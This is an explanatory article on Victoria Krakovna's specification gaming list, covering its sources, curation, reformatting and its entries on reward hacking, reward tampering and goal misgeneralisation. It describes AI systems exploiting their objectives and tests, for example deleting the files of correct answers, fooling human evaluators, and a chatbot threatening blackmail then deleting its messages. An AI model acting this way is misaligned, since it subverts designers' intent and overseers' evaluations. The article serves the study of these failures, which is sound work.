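# Victoria Krakovna's public list of specification gaming examples

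## Specification gaming and the lists that existed before April 2018

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. AI researchers encounter it when they express a goal as a score or rule and the system they are training scores well in a way they didn't anticipate. In April 2018 the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna published a spreadsheet of documented cases, the "master list". Krakovna compiled it largely from collections that other people had already made for their own purposes.

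The best-known case is a boat race in the computer game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was using the game for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. Most players think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for completing the course. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race.

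The trained boat instead settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, arriving just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning itself had worked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper Amodei had co-written earlier that year, gives the general reason for such failures. Nobody has a perfect measure of how well a task has gone, so designers reward a partial one, and a measure that seems to track the goal can stop tracking it once a system optimises the measure hard. This is a version of Goodhart's law. People who play CoastRunners to race probably hit plenty of targets on the way, so for them the score is a fair sign of progress, but the RL agent was rewarded only for its score.

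Specification gaming also happens outside RL. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps those that score best on a fitness function, and a badly chosen fitness function is as open to exploitation as a badly chosen reward. Many researchers also call specification gaming "reward hacking". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the terms as synonyms and divides the cases into two overlapping kinds. In some, the scoring rule is wrong, and the fix is usually to reward something else. In others, the rule may be reasonable, but a bug or gap in the environment lets the system skip the challenge, and the fix is to repair the environment. The boat race is a case of a wrong scoring rule, since the game worked as its makers had built it.

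One reader objected under Krakovna's announcement, in a thread partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and decides to violate it anyway. The definition doesn't require any such knowledge, and the boat's reward, for example, didn't refer to a race.

### A forum post, a web page and an essay

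The oldest of the collections seems to be *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a common topic. Armstrong wanted past examples that would get people thinking about how AIs could misbehave. His short post lists half a dozen cases from papers and press articles, with little commentary. In one, an algorithm pauses a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. In another, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball stays beside it and vibrates.

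The most intricate case is Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and gave each a numerical "Worth". Lenat noticed that the Worth of one new rule kept climbing. The rule did no useful work; it looked up the concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name into the slot that recorded their creator.

Readers added their own cases in the comments. One had used a school timetabling program to minimise students' walks between two buildings a kilometre apart. Someone had forgotten to enter the distances for a cafeteria, so the program treated them as zero. It produced a timetable with no transfers, because on paper every student passed instantly from one building to the other through the cafeteria.

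Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, came to the subject through a false story in which the military trains a neural network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds no original behind them, only a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered asking at a talk in the 1960s. Branwen's index, the *‘NN’ directory*, dates the page to 2011.

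In the section "Alternative Examples", Branwen offers real cases to use in place of the tank legend, chosen to illustrate a different problem. The legend is about biased data, which better data can fix. Branwen argues that when the reward function is wrong, more data does not help, and a better algorithm makes things worse because it optimizes the wrong objective more effectively. Branwen knew of no comprehensive list apart from the digital evolution paper described below, and so listed examples "found or recall[ed]" and asked readers for more.

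Branwen's collection is the broadest and the most loosely sourced. It includes journal papers, tweets, forum comments and a story about dolphins that learned to make litter because their trainers rewarded them for handing it in. In one entry, a genetic algorithm (a type of evolutionary algorithm) was supposed to classify images but instead inferred the labels from where the files were stored on the hard drive, which it could detect from timing. The source is a comment on Hacker News, a technology discussion site. Branwen has kept adding cases since April 2018, so the page now has more than Krakovna could draw on. Even so, when readers later praised the master list, Krakovna replied under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the LessWrong copy of the announcement, that much of the credit belonged to Branwen.

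Much less is on record about the list that the machine learning researcher Catherine Olsson kept. Krakovna thanks Olsson in the announcement, and *Specification Gaming Examples*, a later saved copy of the master list, credits Olsson with two cases. One is Eurisko's false authorship, shared with Armstrong. The other, shared with Branwen, is a simulated four-legged robot that had to carry a ball on its back. It dropped the ball into a leg joint, where the ball could not fall any further, and wiggled across the floor. The credits don't show why or how Olsson started collecting examples.

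Alex Irpan, who was working in robotics, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* on 14 February 2018 to explain to newcomers why RL with deep neural networks is much harder than its demonstrations suggest, not to compile a list. Most of the essay's complaints have nothing to do with gaming. For instance, the methods need about 83 hours of play to reach human level on a typical Atari game that a person picks up in minutes. Reward functions are one difficulty among several. Irpan admits he was annoyed by the boat race when OpenAI published it, because the point seemed blindingly obvious, but he changed his mind after finding that no other video made the point so well.

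Some of Irpan's cases come from papers, and others are hearsay. In one of the papers, a robot arm was learning to stack Lego bricks, and part of its reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to tip the brick over, which raises the bottom face without lifting the brick. In one of the secondhand stories, a speaker at a talk had trained a simulated hand to hammer in a nail, with a reward for how far the nail went in, and the hand punched the nail with its own limbs. When the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan says that these stories are secondhand and that he has seen no videos of them, but he finds them plausible after his own experience with RL.

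He also points out that reward hacking is the exception, which is easy to forget when reading a page of such stories. Far more often, RL fails because the system gets stuck on a mediocre habit. Irpan's example is a simulated two-legged runner that learned to flip over and shuffle forward on its back. Running would have earned more reward, so the reward function was not at fault, but training never got that far.

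### Twenty-seven anecdotes from digital evolution

The largest body of older material came from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms to breed programs, circuits and simulated creatures. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, March 2018) set out to record stories that these researchers had told at conferences and in the lab but rarely published. An experiment that exploits a bug looks like a failed experiment, so researchers would usually fix the bug and run it again. The paper's main argument, which is about evolution rather than safety, is that surprising, inventive solutions may appear in any complex evolving system, not only in living things.

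The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists, received more than 90 submissions and chose 27, which represent the work of over 50 researchers. The abstract calls the collection "fact-checked", but the introduction describes only the call and the selection, not a procedure for checking. Readers mainly have to rely on the accounts being first-hand and on many of them citing a publication, which is still much better assurance than hearsay would offer.

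Lehman and colleagues sort the anecdotes into four groups. In the first, "selection gone wild", evolution maximises the measure the experimenter chose but misses what the experimenter meant. In the second, evolution exploits bugs in software or hardware. The third contains solutions that were better than expected, and the fourth contains solutions that resemble those found in nature.

A clear case of a measure going wrong involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests a variant passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained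 the same numbers as the input, a requirement no human programmer would have needed to be told.

Closing one such gap tends to expose another. In a different GenProg experiment, the tests compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files, and one variant deleted the files. The tests then had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that variant and to other broken variants. In another case, researchers limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

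Another case comes from Charles Ofria, who was studying how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. These organisms are small programs that copy themselves, and they can copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study robustness to mutation without organisms also getting faster. So he had the system pause at every mutation, measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent.

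Replication rates levelled off, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they met those inputs, in effect playing dead, but replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the organisms now performed the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it passed, it still gained from the task half the time. Ofria finally solved the problem by dropping the separate test, tracking replication rates along each line of descent, and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

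The playing-dead example fits the definition of specification gaming less neatly than the empty-list example does. Ofria's organisms had no fitness function. They competed to copy themselves, and they got around a filter he had added to that competition. The example counts only if "objective" is read broadly enough to include whatever the experimenter set up to get the result he wanted.

Lehman and colleagues write that the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. This is compatible with Irpan's seemingly opposite verdict, because Irpan has in mind everything that goes wrong in training, most of which is dull, while Lehman's contributors were answering a request for surprises. Neither claim was based on figures.

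### What the scattering meant in practice

By March 2018, examples were spread across a forum post and its comments, half of a web page about tanks, the middle of a long essay and an academic paper, each of which described cases in its own way. Many cases appeared in more than one source. The bicycle, the soccer robot, Tetris and Eurisko are in both Armstrong's post and Branwen's section, and the boat race and the Lego bricks are in both Branwen's section and Irpan's essay.

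The versions did not always agree. Armstrong and Branwen both describe a simulated bicycle that earned reward for progress towards a destination and received no penalty for riding away from it. Armstrong says it rode in tiny circles near the start, while Branwen says it circled the goal. Finding out which is right would require checking the original 1998 paper by Randløv and Alstrøm. Descriptions of the boat race also varied. OpenAI wrote of targets, Irpan of power-ups that help a player finish sooner, and DeepMind (2020) later of green blocks. In June 2018 Irpan added a note at the top of his essay asking people to cite the papers his examples came from rather than the essay.

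Deciding which examples belonged on a list was harder. The forecasting group AI Impacts published *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) three days before Irpan's essay, and openly included both misspecified goals and optimisation that had succeeded in an unexpected way. Branwen includes an evolved circuit that was meant to be an oscillator and worked by picking up radio signals from nearby computers, but wonders whether it should count, since the circuit did its job.

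Armstrong's post had the same problem. It includes a claim that the AI in the video game *Elite Dangerous* had begun crafting superweapons. A commenter traced the story to a post by one of the game's programmers and concluded that a networking bug had mixed up the weapons' statistics, with no learning involved. The commenter also set aside as a case of biased data an entry about software that may have used mascara to tell men from women in photographs of irises. The commenter found that the remaining entries checked out. The superweapons story still appeared later in Krakovna's spreadsheet, with credit to Armstrong.

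## The 2018 master list: submissions, selection and the first 50 examples

Krakovna published the master list as a Google spreadsheet on 2 April 2018. She works on AI safety at DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. She announced the list on her personal blog in a three-paragraph post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. The same text appeared on LessWrong and on its companion site for alignment research, the Alignment Forum. The post linked to a form where readers could submit cases she had missed.

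Krakovna said she compiled the master list because the examples were scattered across several lists. She wanted hers to be "comprehensive and up-to-date" and to serve AI safety research and discussion in general.

Krakovna thanked Branwen, Olsson, Irpan "and others". She did not name Lehman at first, although the later saved copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, credits twelve rows to the digital evolution paper, more than to any other source. She thanks him in the version of the post that Longterm Wiki saved in 2026.

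### From a submission to a row

Around the end of 2019, Krakovna reviewed her own post on LessWrong and described her part in the work. She receives examples through the form or takes them from one of the older lists, usually with a summary. She decides whether each one fits the definition, puts it in the common format, and shortens or clarifies the summary if necessary. She credits the people who made the older lists and those who fill in the form with the hard part, finding and summarising the examples.

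Readers can propose entries, but Krakovna decides which ones to include. One reader suggested in a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI* on LessWrong that the list might some day become a wiki page.

The saved copy, which dates from 2021 or later, has eight columns: title, description, video or image, authors, original source, a link to that source, the person or list that passed the case on, and another link. Listing the source separately from the credit makes it easy to find the original evidence. The Lego row, for example, cites the 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues and credits Irpan for pointing it out.

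The descriptions are short, sometimes too short. The boat race entry is sixteen words long and describes an agent that "goes in a circle hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race". A reader new to the story can't tell that the game awarded points for hitting targets, or that the boat outscored human players. Without those two facts, the boat seems to have simply failed to learn. The rows on GenProg, the program-repair system, are clearer because they give both the evaluation metric ("the output of sort is in sorted order") and the solution ("always output the empty set"), which makes the gap between the two obvious.

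Merging the lists did not settle their disagreements. On the simulated bicycle, Krakovna's row credits Branwen and follows his version, not Armstrong's.

Some contributors appear to have sent in their own work. The saved copy credits Peter Vamplew for a case from his 2004 paper on teaching with Lego robots. His robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and it earned reward for staying on a track. It learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns, so it never had to follow the curve. Four other rows carry the credit "Anonymous form submission".

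Some of the sources are much weaker evidence than others. One row quotes a tweet by someone who had connected a neural network to a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and rewarded it for speed while penalising it for hitting its bumper sensors. The network learned to drive backwards, because there are no bumpers on the back. The credit goes to a Tumblr blog. This is a clear example of specification gaming if it happened, but the tweet is the row's only evidence.

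### What counts as a hack

In her announcement, Krakovna concedes that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category" and limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Her later review also excludes behaviour or solutions that are simply surprising.

Together, these remarks suggest a rough test. The system has to do well on the measure it was given, and the result has to differ from what the designer wanted. Irpan's simulated runner, which shuffled along on its back, fails the first condition because running would have earned it more reward. A strange solution that does what the designer wanted fails the second.

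Several rows in the saved copy pass this test only on a generous reading. In one, a genetic algorithm designed a circuit with a logic gate that was connected to nothing, yet the circuit stopped working without it because evolution had exploited physical peculiarities of the chip. The circuit still did what its designer wanted. So did the radio that stood in for an oscillator, an example Krakovna included although Branwen had doubts about it. In another row, researchers had disabled a robot arm's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the gripper open. Whether that is gaming depends on whether the researchers wanted the arm to handle the box by any means or only without the gripper, which is unclear from the row.

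In other cases Krakovna kept a doubtful example and put the doubt in the description. In the row on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent made a key reappear by exploiting a flaw in the emulator. A note in brackets says this may be an intended feature of the game and links to the discussion. The *Elite Dangerous* row likewise quotes the networking explanation for the superweapons, and if that explanation is right, the case doesn't belong on the list.

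At least one entry has since disappeared. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, a November 2018 write-up of the list, mentions a skin cancer model that rated lesions as more likely to be malignant if the photograph included a ruler. The saved copy does not include that case, probably because the fault lay in the photographs and not in the objective, which is the problem that the tank legend illustrates. But the same reasoning would remove an entry that the saved copy still includes, about neural networks evolved to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The networks learned nothing about mushrooms because the two kinds came in alternating order, and they could classify them by order alone.

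The list also falls short of its stated aim of being comprehensive. The saved copy omits Branwen's litter-making dolphins, presumably because they are not AI systems. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that this restriction has a drawback, since studying how people game the measures set for them might help to categorise the ways AI does it. The copy also omits Irpan's simulated hand that threw a hammer at a nail. Irpan heard the story secondhand, so there may have been nothing to put under "original source", although a Hacker News comment was a sufficient source for the entry on a genetic algorithm that read image labels from the timing of a hard drive.

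### The attention of November 2018

The list reached a wider public over a few days in November 2018, seven months after its launch. On 9 November Robert Schaefer, a research engineer at MIT, pointed subscribers of a system safety mailing list to the spreadsheet in a message titled *AI and safety* (2018). The next day Samuel Rødal posted a link to it on LessWrong, apparently without realising that Krakovna had announced it there in April. When the duplicate was noticed, another user thought it could stay as long as the two posts linked to each other. Hackaday, a site for hardware hobbyists, mentioned the list on 11 November. By 12 November another blog was quoting Jason Kottke's *How AI Agents Cheat* (2018), and Boing Boing picked up the list from Kottke.

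Krakovna commented under Rødal's link that the attention had brought in a number of new submissions, and invited people to look at the latest version. Kottke and Boing Boing both quoted one anonymous submission, which Kottke called "a doozy". It describes a 1994 artificial life simulation in which staying alive used energy but giving birth did not. One species evolved to sit around and mate, producing children that it could eat, or mate with to produce more edible children.

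Kottke and Boing Boing mostly copied Krakovna's descriptions word for word, which was easy because each is only a sentence or two long and makes sense alone. Hackaday retold them and described the spreadsheet as a list of "scholarly references", although the source for at least one entry is a Hacker News comment.

A complaint under Krakovna's blog post was that "gaming" and "hack" imply a deliberate violation, and many people did take the examples that way. Hackaday compared the systems to "a devious child" who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep, and such a child knows what the parent meant. Boing Boing found some of the cases so clever that it was "almost impossible not to impute perverse motives". Krakovna herself wrote in her review that it was fun to read about AI "cheating".

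Some of the descriptions encourage this reading. In one row, a simulated robot hand "pretends to grasp an object" by moving between the object and the camera, "to trick the human evaluator". The hand was learning from people's judgements of what they saw. From the camera's angle, it looked as if it was holding the object, so the evaluators approved, and training made the movement more common. A system could learn this without any concept of an evaluator or of deception.

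Still, it is hard to find a better word than "gaming". "Unintended behaviour" would avoid the suggestion of cunning, but it would also include every runner that gets stuck on its back, and Krakovna was trying to exclude those cases. The same objection applies to her selection rule, "clearly hacks", which works only if "hack" describes the solution and implies nothing about the system's motives.

### Thirty entries become fifty

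The figures for the list's early growth come from Krakovna's review of her post for LessWrong's 2018 Review, in which users judged how well that year's posts had held up. *The Review Phase*, which announced the reviewing stage, first set a deadline of 31 December and later extended it to 13 January. The voting results followed on 24 January 2020, so Krakovna most likely wrote her review in December 2019 or early January 2020.

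She reported that the list had 30 examples when she posted it and that readers had since contributed 20 more through the form. Some of the additions were years old. The cannibals came from work published in 1994, and another anonymous submission cited a 2008 paper on evolving opponents for a strategy game. In that experiment, programs that lost a match were more likely to be eliminated, and several evolved ways to crash the game.

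The list also kept up with new research. Ten rows in the saved copy cite sources from 2019, although some of those rows may have been added after the review. In one, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents moved by applying forces to themselves, and the simulator let them do this while standing on a box, so seekers learned to ride boxes to the hiders. That row is credited to Branwen's page, so the list was evidently still drawing examples from that older collection.

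Krakovna estimated that she had spent around 10 hours creating and maintaining the list, including setting up the spreadsheet, which averages 12 minutes for each of the 50 entries. That is enough time to judge whether a summary fits the definition and to tidy its wording, but not to read many of the original papers closely. The accuracy of an entry therefore depends mostly on whoever first summarised the case.

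Krakovna was surprised by how widely people used and cited the list, and thought this was because it was "fun, standardized, up-to-date, comprehensive, and collaborative". She had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter. She thought that a spreadsheet in a standard format was easier to refer to, and that people could feel some ownership of a list they had helped to write. She concluded that tools for safety outreach are more likely to have an impact if people find them fun and easy to engage with. Since the list had taken so little work, she also wondered what similar resources nobody had yet bothered to make.

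These are Krakovna's own impressions, and she gave no figures for the list's use. The events of November 2018 support some of them better than others. Boing Boing called the list "incredibly fun-to-read", and the copied descriptions suggest that the format mattered as well. None of the coverage depended on whether the list was complete. Branwen's page already had many of the same stories, with more commentary, but they were halfway down an essay about tanks.

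LessWrong users voted the post into the top ten of the 20 posts about AI in the 2018 Review. It was among the shortest of them, and nearly all of its value was in the material it linked to.

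## From about 60 to about 70 examples: new descriptions, categories and language models

By April 2020 the master list had grown to around 60 examples, according to *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). This DeepMind blog post uses cases from the list to explain why systems game their objectives.

Krakovna and colleagues write that whether gaming is a problem depends on what the researchers want. Loopholes don't matter to someone who uses Atari games to test learning algorithms and wants a high score, but they do matter to someone who wants Lego bricks stacked. The post places unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from a robot arm flipping a brick it was supposed to stack to Move 37, with which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in its match against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish desirable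 solutions from undesirable ones. Krakovna's rule of listing only clear hacks therefore leaves the middle of the spectrum to her judgement.

### Two saved copies

Two copies of the spreadsheet, saved by other people, show roughly how it changed afterwards. Neither has a date, and only their contents suggest which came first. The earlier copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, is in Nicholas Johnson's code repository and has 62 entries. The later copy, from an AI research group called the Equiano Institute, has 69. It is mistitled *Goal Misgeneralisation* but contains the specification gaming list.

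The earlier copy links to a separate sheet that DeepMind announced in October 2022, so it probably dates from around then or later. It has no entries on Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Rose Hadshar, who was collecting evidence on AI risk with AI Impacts, quoted two such entries from the list on 5 September 2023 in a forum thread, *Strongest real-world examples supporting AI risk claims?* Hadshar's quotations use the list's old format, with one description per case, and include the Roomba that learned to drive backwards. The later copy has the Bing cases in a new format and omits the Roomba, which suggests that the list was rewritten after Hadshar's post.

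*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, October 2023) put the list at "over 70 examples". This may be because the list had 71 entries after all the new ones were added and before any old ones were removed, but this is a guess.

The later copy omits two entries, the Roomba and the neural networks that were supposed to recognise poisonous mushrooms. Neither copy gives a reason. Nine entries are new, and six of them are about language models. In the other three, a search for molecules that bind to proteins turned up unrealistic ones that the scoring formula accepted, a simulated walker rewarded for moving at a target speed learned to walk on one leg, and an image generator produced the words "five tigers" instead of tigers.

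By the time of the earlier copy, the list had moved beyond the collections it started from, which are credited in 26 of its 62 rows. Lehman and colleagues' digital evolution paper is credited in 12 rows, Branwen's page in 10, and Irpan and Armstrong in two each. Some of the credits to the paper and to Branwen's page are shared with other people. Two more rows have no credit but cite the digital evolution paper as their original source, which would bring the total to 28. Another six rows have no credit.

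Most of the remaining rows name individuals. Jan Leike has five, and Matthew Rahtz and Ramana Kumar have one each; all three co-wrote the 2020 post with Krakovna. Rohin Shah, who was at DeepMind by 2022, has three. The list was collaborative, as Krakovna said, but a fair share of the contributions came from people she worked with. The form must have brought in more than the four anonymous submissions, because Krakovna had already counted 20 by the time of her review. Contributors who gave their names are presumably credited by name.

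### Intended goal, behaviour and misspecified goal

The biggest change was to the descriptions, each of which is split in the later copy into an intended goal, a behaviour and a misspecified goal. Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew, who had earlier contributed the line-following robot example, for help with writing "more structured and informative descriptions" in the version of her announcement that Longterm Wiki saved in 2026.

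The Lego case was already one of the better descriptions. The earlier copy gives both the desired behaviour and the rule for the reward, which the agent earned by getting the red block's bottom face above a certain height. The later copy divides this up:

- **Intended goal:** "Stack a red block on top of a blue block".
- **Behaviour:** the agent flips the red block and doesn't lift it onto the blue one.
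- **Misspecified goal:** "Maximize the height of the bottom face of the red block".

The new description makes the gap between the first and third lines easy to see, but the threshold in the old one explains the behaviour better. If the agent had to maximise the height, lifting the block into the air would work better than flipping it. A flipped block's bottom face is about one block's height above the table, the same height as if the block were sitting on the blue one, so flipping also meets a threshold set for stacking. Krakovna and colleagues give two conditions that a fuller specification would include: the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block.

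The new format helps most where the old description left out what the agent was scored on. The boat race entry now lists the reward blocks along the track as the misspecified goal, so the boat no longer seems to have simply failed to learn. The format also settles some doubtful cases. According to the later copy, the researchers who disabled a robot arm's gripper wanted the arm to move a box without using the gripper, but rewarded it only for getting the box to a target location.

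In other rows, someone seems to have worked backwards from the behaviour to the intended goal. The evolved radio that stood in for an oscillator produced the signal its designers asked for, but it counts as gaming in the later copy because the intended goal is listed as an oscillator circuit and the misspecified goal as a circuit that produces an oscillating pattern. For an agent that exploited the Atari game Qbert, the intended goal is to play "in a human-like manner", but nothing in the row shows that the researchers wanted this. The source is a paper on benchmarking evolution strategies, the setting in which Krakovna and colleagues consider loopholes unimportant.

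For several simulated creatures, the intended and misspecified goals differ only by a phrase. For the creatures that clapped their body parts together, the intended goal was to maximise jumping height, and the misspecified goal was to maximise jumping height "in a physics simulator". The phrase is accurate, since the creatures got free energy from a flaw in the simulator, but it would also apply to any other simulated creature, including one that jumped properly.

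The later copy also corrects some attributions. The earlier copy credits the vibrating soccer robot to Ng and colleagues, whose 1999 paper mentions it. The later one has "Andrew and Teller, cited in Ng et al", which makes clear that the story is secondhand. The aircraft landing entry, however, became less accurate. The earlier copy names Feldt, who published the experiment in 1998, while the later one lists Lehman and colleagues as the authors, although they only retold it.

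The later copy's description of the "suffocation" entry is almost certainly wrong. The earlier copy quotes a game developer who had to remove a strategy by which creatures "could gain energy by suffocating themselves". The later copy keeps the title and source but describes creatures that mate to produce edible children. This description repeats the older "Indolent Cannibals" entry almost word for word, with "due to a bug" added. Someone probably pasted the wrong text while editing or copying the spreadsheet.

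The same uncertainty affects other differences. The later copy gradually becomes terser, and its last two rows list no goals, so the copyist may have shortened it. It omits the note that the reappearing key in Montezuma's Revenge may be an intended feature of the game. It also omits the networking explanation for the *Elite Dangerous* superweapons and states that the AI exploited a bug. If Krakovna made these cuts, her list presented two of its weakest examples with more certainty than before.

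### Seven entries about language models

The earlier copy has one entry about a language model, from a 2019 experiment in fine-tuning on human preferences. A programming error flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people liked least. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also flipped the sign of a penalty that normally keeps the output close to ordinary language, so the model produced fluent, obscene text. The later copy renames the entry "Negative sentiment" and gives the misspecified goal as text that maximises positive human feedback, although the researchers intended that goal and the error made them reward the opposite.

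The clearest of the six new cases is from a 2017 paper on summarising text. A model trained only to score well on ROUGE, a standard measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary, produced gibberish. As in the boat race, it scored well without doing the intended task.

The two Bing entries are much harder to defend. In one, the chatbot kept trying to persuade a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. In the other, it threatened a user with blackmail and then deleted its messages. The later copy gives the misspecified goal in both cases as producing the most likely next word. A threat might be the most likely continuation of a hostile conversation, but the entries offer no evidence that it was, and an outsider can't tell what the chatbot was rewarded for without knowing how Microsoft trained it. Hadshar commented on each case, "I don't understand the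 link to specification gaming here".

Meta's Galactica, which invented scientific papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors, raises a similar difficulty. The later copy gives its intended goal as helping scientists write papers by providing correct information, and its misspecified goal as helping scientists write papers. Nobody can compute a score from either goal. The model may have lacked information about which papers existed, which would be a capability failure. In an interview that Hadshar quotes, Krakovna said of deciding whether some language model examples are gaming or capability failures, "I think sometimes there's a bit of a judgment call there".

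The last two entries come from a single study by Perez and colleagues. One is about sycophancy, in which models tend to agree with the user's views. In the other, on power-seeking, larger models and models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback more often expressed a willingness to pursue goals such as gaining power. The later copy attributes sycophancy to a goal of resembling the training data, and power-seeking to a goal of pleasing human raters. Hadshar doubts that either behaviour shows a system seeking power. A model may say it wants power because its training data contains similar text, and saying so is different from seeking power. If imitation explains the answers, the later copy gives the wrong misspecified goal for the power-seeking entry.

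Neither copy has an entry on a reasoning model, a language model trained with RL to work through a problem before it answers. The newest sources in the later copy are from 2023, and researchers publicised many cases of these models exploiting their tasks from late 2024 on. The list may have gained entries since the later copy was made, as Krakovna's post still linked to the spreadsheet and the submission form in March 2026.

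### Sorting by type and by cause

The later copy labels each entry with a type of system. Counting the labels, and grouping those that differ only in wording, gives:

| Type of system | Entries |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms, including simulated creatures and organisms | 26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 24 |
| Language models | 7 |
| Reward modelling | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 7 |

Evolution is still the largest group, though most discussion of specification gaming concerns RL. The labels overlap because some refer to what the system is and others to how it was trained. For example, the model with the flipped reward is listed under language models but was trained with RL. "Reward modelling" covers cases in which the agent exploited a reward model, a learned stand-in for the reward function that is usually trained on human judgements. In one, the reward model for the Atari game Hero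 rewarded shots that narrowly missed a spider, so the agent kept shooting and missing. A robot arm that fooled a classifier trained to recognise success is listed under RL, although the classifier served the same purpose as a reward model.

The labels also don't indicate what was wrong with the objective. Krakovna has proposed two ways of sorting cases by cause, and they treat software bugs differently.

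In her review of the list around the end of 2019, she distinguished reward gaming from reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has defined the reward function incorrectly, as in the boat race. In reward tampering, it is implemented incorrectly or is embedded in the environment. Her example of tampering was one of the list's two cases from Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. An evolved agent found a bug that stopped the game from advancing to the second round. The cubes blinked and the agent collected close to a million points, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. In the other Qbert case, which involves no bug, the agent lures an enemy into following it off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever.

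The 2020 post sorts examples by cause in more detail. One cause is badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping gives a system extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, but these can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". In that case, the designer assigns every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), and the extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor for future reward. If γ is 1, any loop back to the same state earns no extra reward overall, so the simulated bicycle would have gained none by circling.

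Other causes are an incomplete description of the desired outcome, as with the Lego block, and mistakes in human feedback or in the reward model trained on it. Another group of examples involves simulator bugs, such as a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem in these cases is the designer's false assumption about how the simulator works, and that similar mistakes could happen outside a simulator. For example, someone who specifies a task for a traffic system might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

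They treat tampering as a separate problem, in which a system manipulates the physical representation of its objective, whether that is a reward function stored on a computer or preferences in someone's head. The traffic system might nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that their preferences become easier to satisfy. Under this definition the Qbert bug is no longer tampering, because the agent exploited the game and did not change the scoring rule. The change affects much of the list, since more than a dozen entries depend on bugs.

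The narrower definition is more useful. Even in 2019, Krakovna thought that an agent taking control of its reward channel would be "qualitatively different" from one exploiting bugs, though she knew of no real examples. But her list arguably already had one, in which GenProg deleted the files of correct answers that its output was compared with. GenProg had no control over how the comparison was made, but deleting those files is closer to tampering than anything in Qbert.

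### A separate sheet for goal misgeneralisation

Entries in the new format include a misspecified goal, but some failures don't have one. In October 2022, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues announced a second public spreadsheet, with its own submission form, in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*. The spreadsheet collects cases of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues an undesired goal in new situations even though its training specification was correct.

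The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following, although it could observe that its reward was negative. The reward function was not at fault, because training had only rewarded visiting the spheres in the correct order. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. They count that as a capability failure, because the agent was no longer doing anything competently.

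A table in Shah and Krakovna's *AGI safety course workbook* distinguishes three kinds of failure by whether the training data was incorrect and whether the system acts competently towards a goal. In specification gaming, both are true. In goal misgeneralisation, only the second is true, and in a capability failure, neither is. Students then classify some examples, including the Lego block and the Qbert cliff. The workbook cites a 2018 bug report as the source of the Lego case, but the master list attributes it to a 2017 paper by Popov and colleagues. The bug report on the list is about a different robot arm, which moved a table instead of the block on it.

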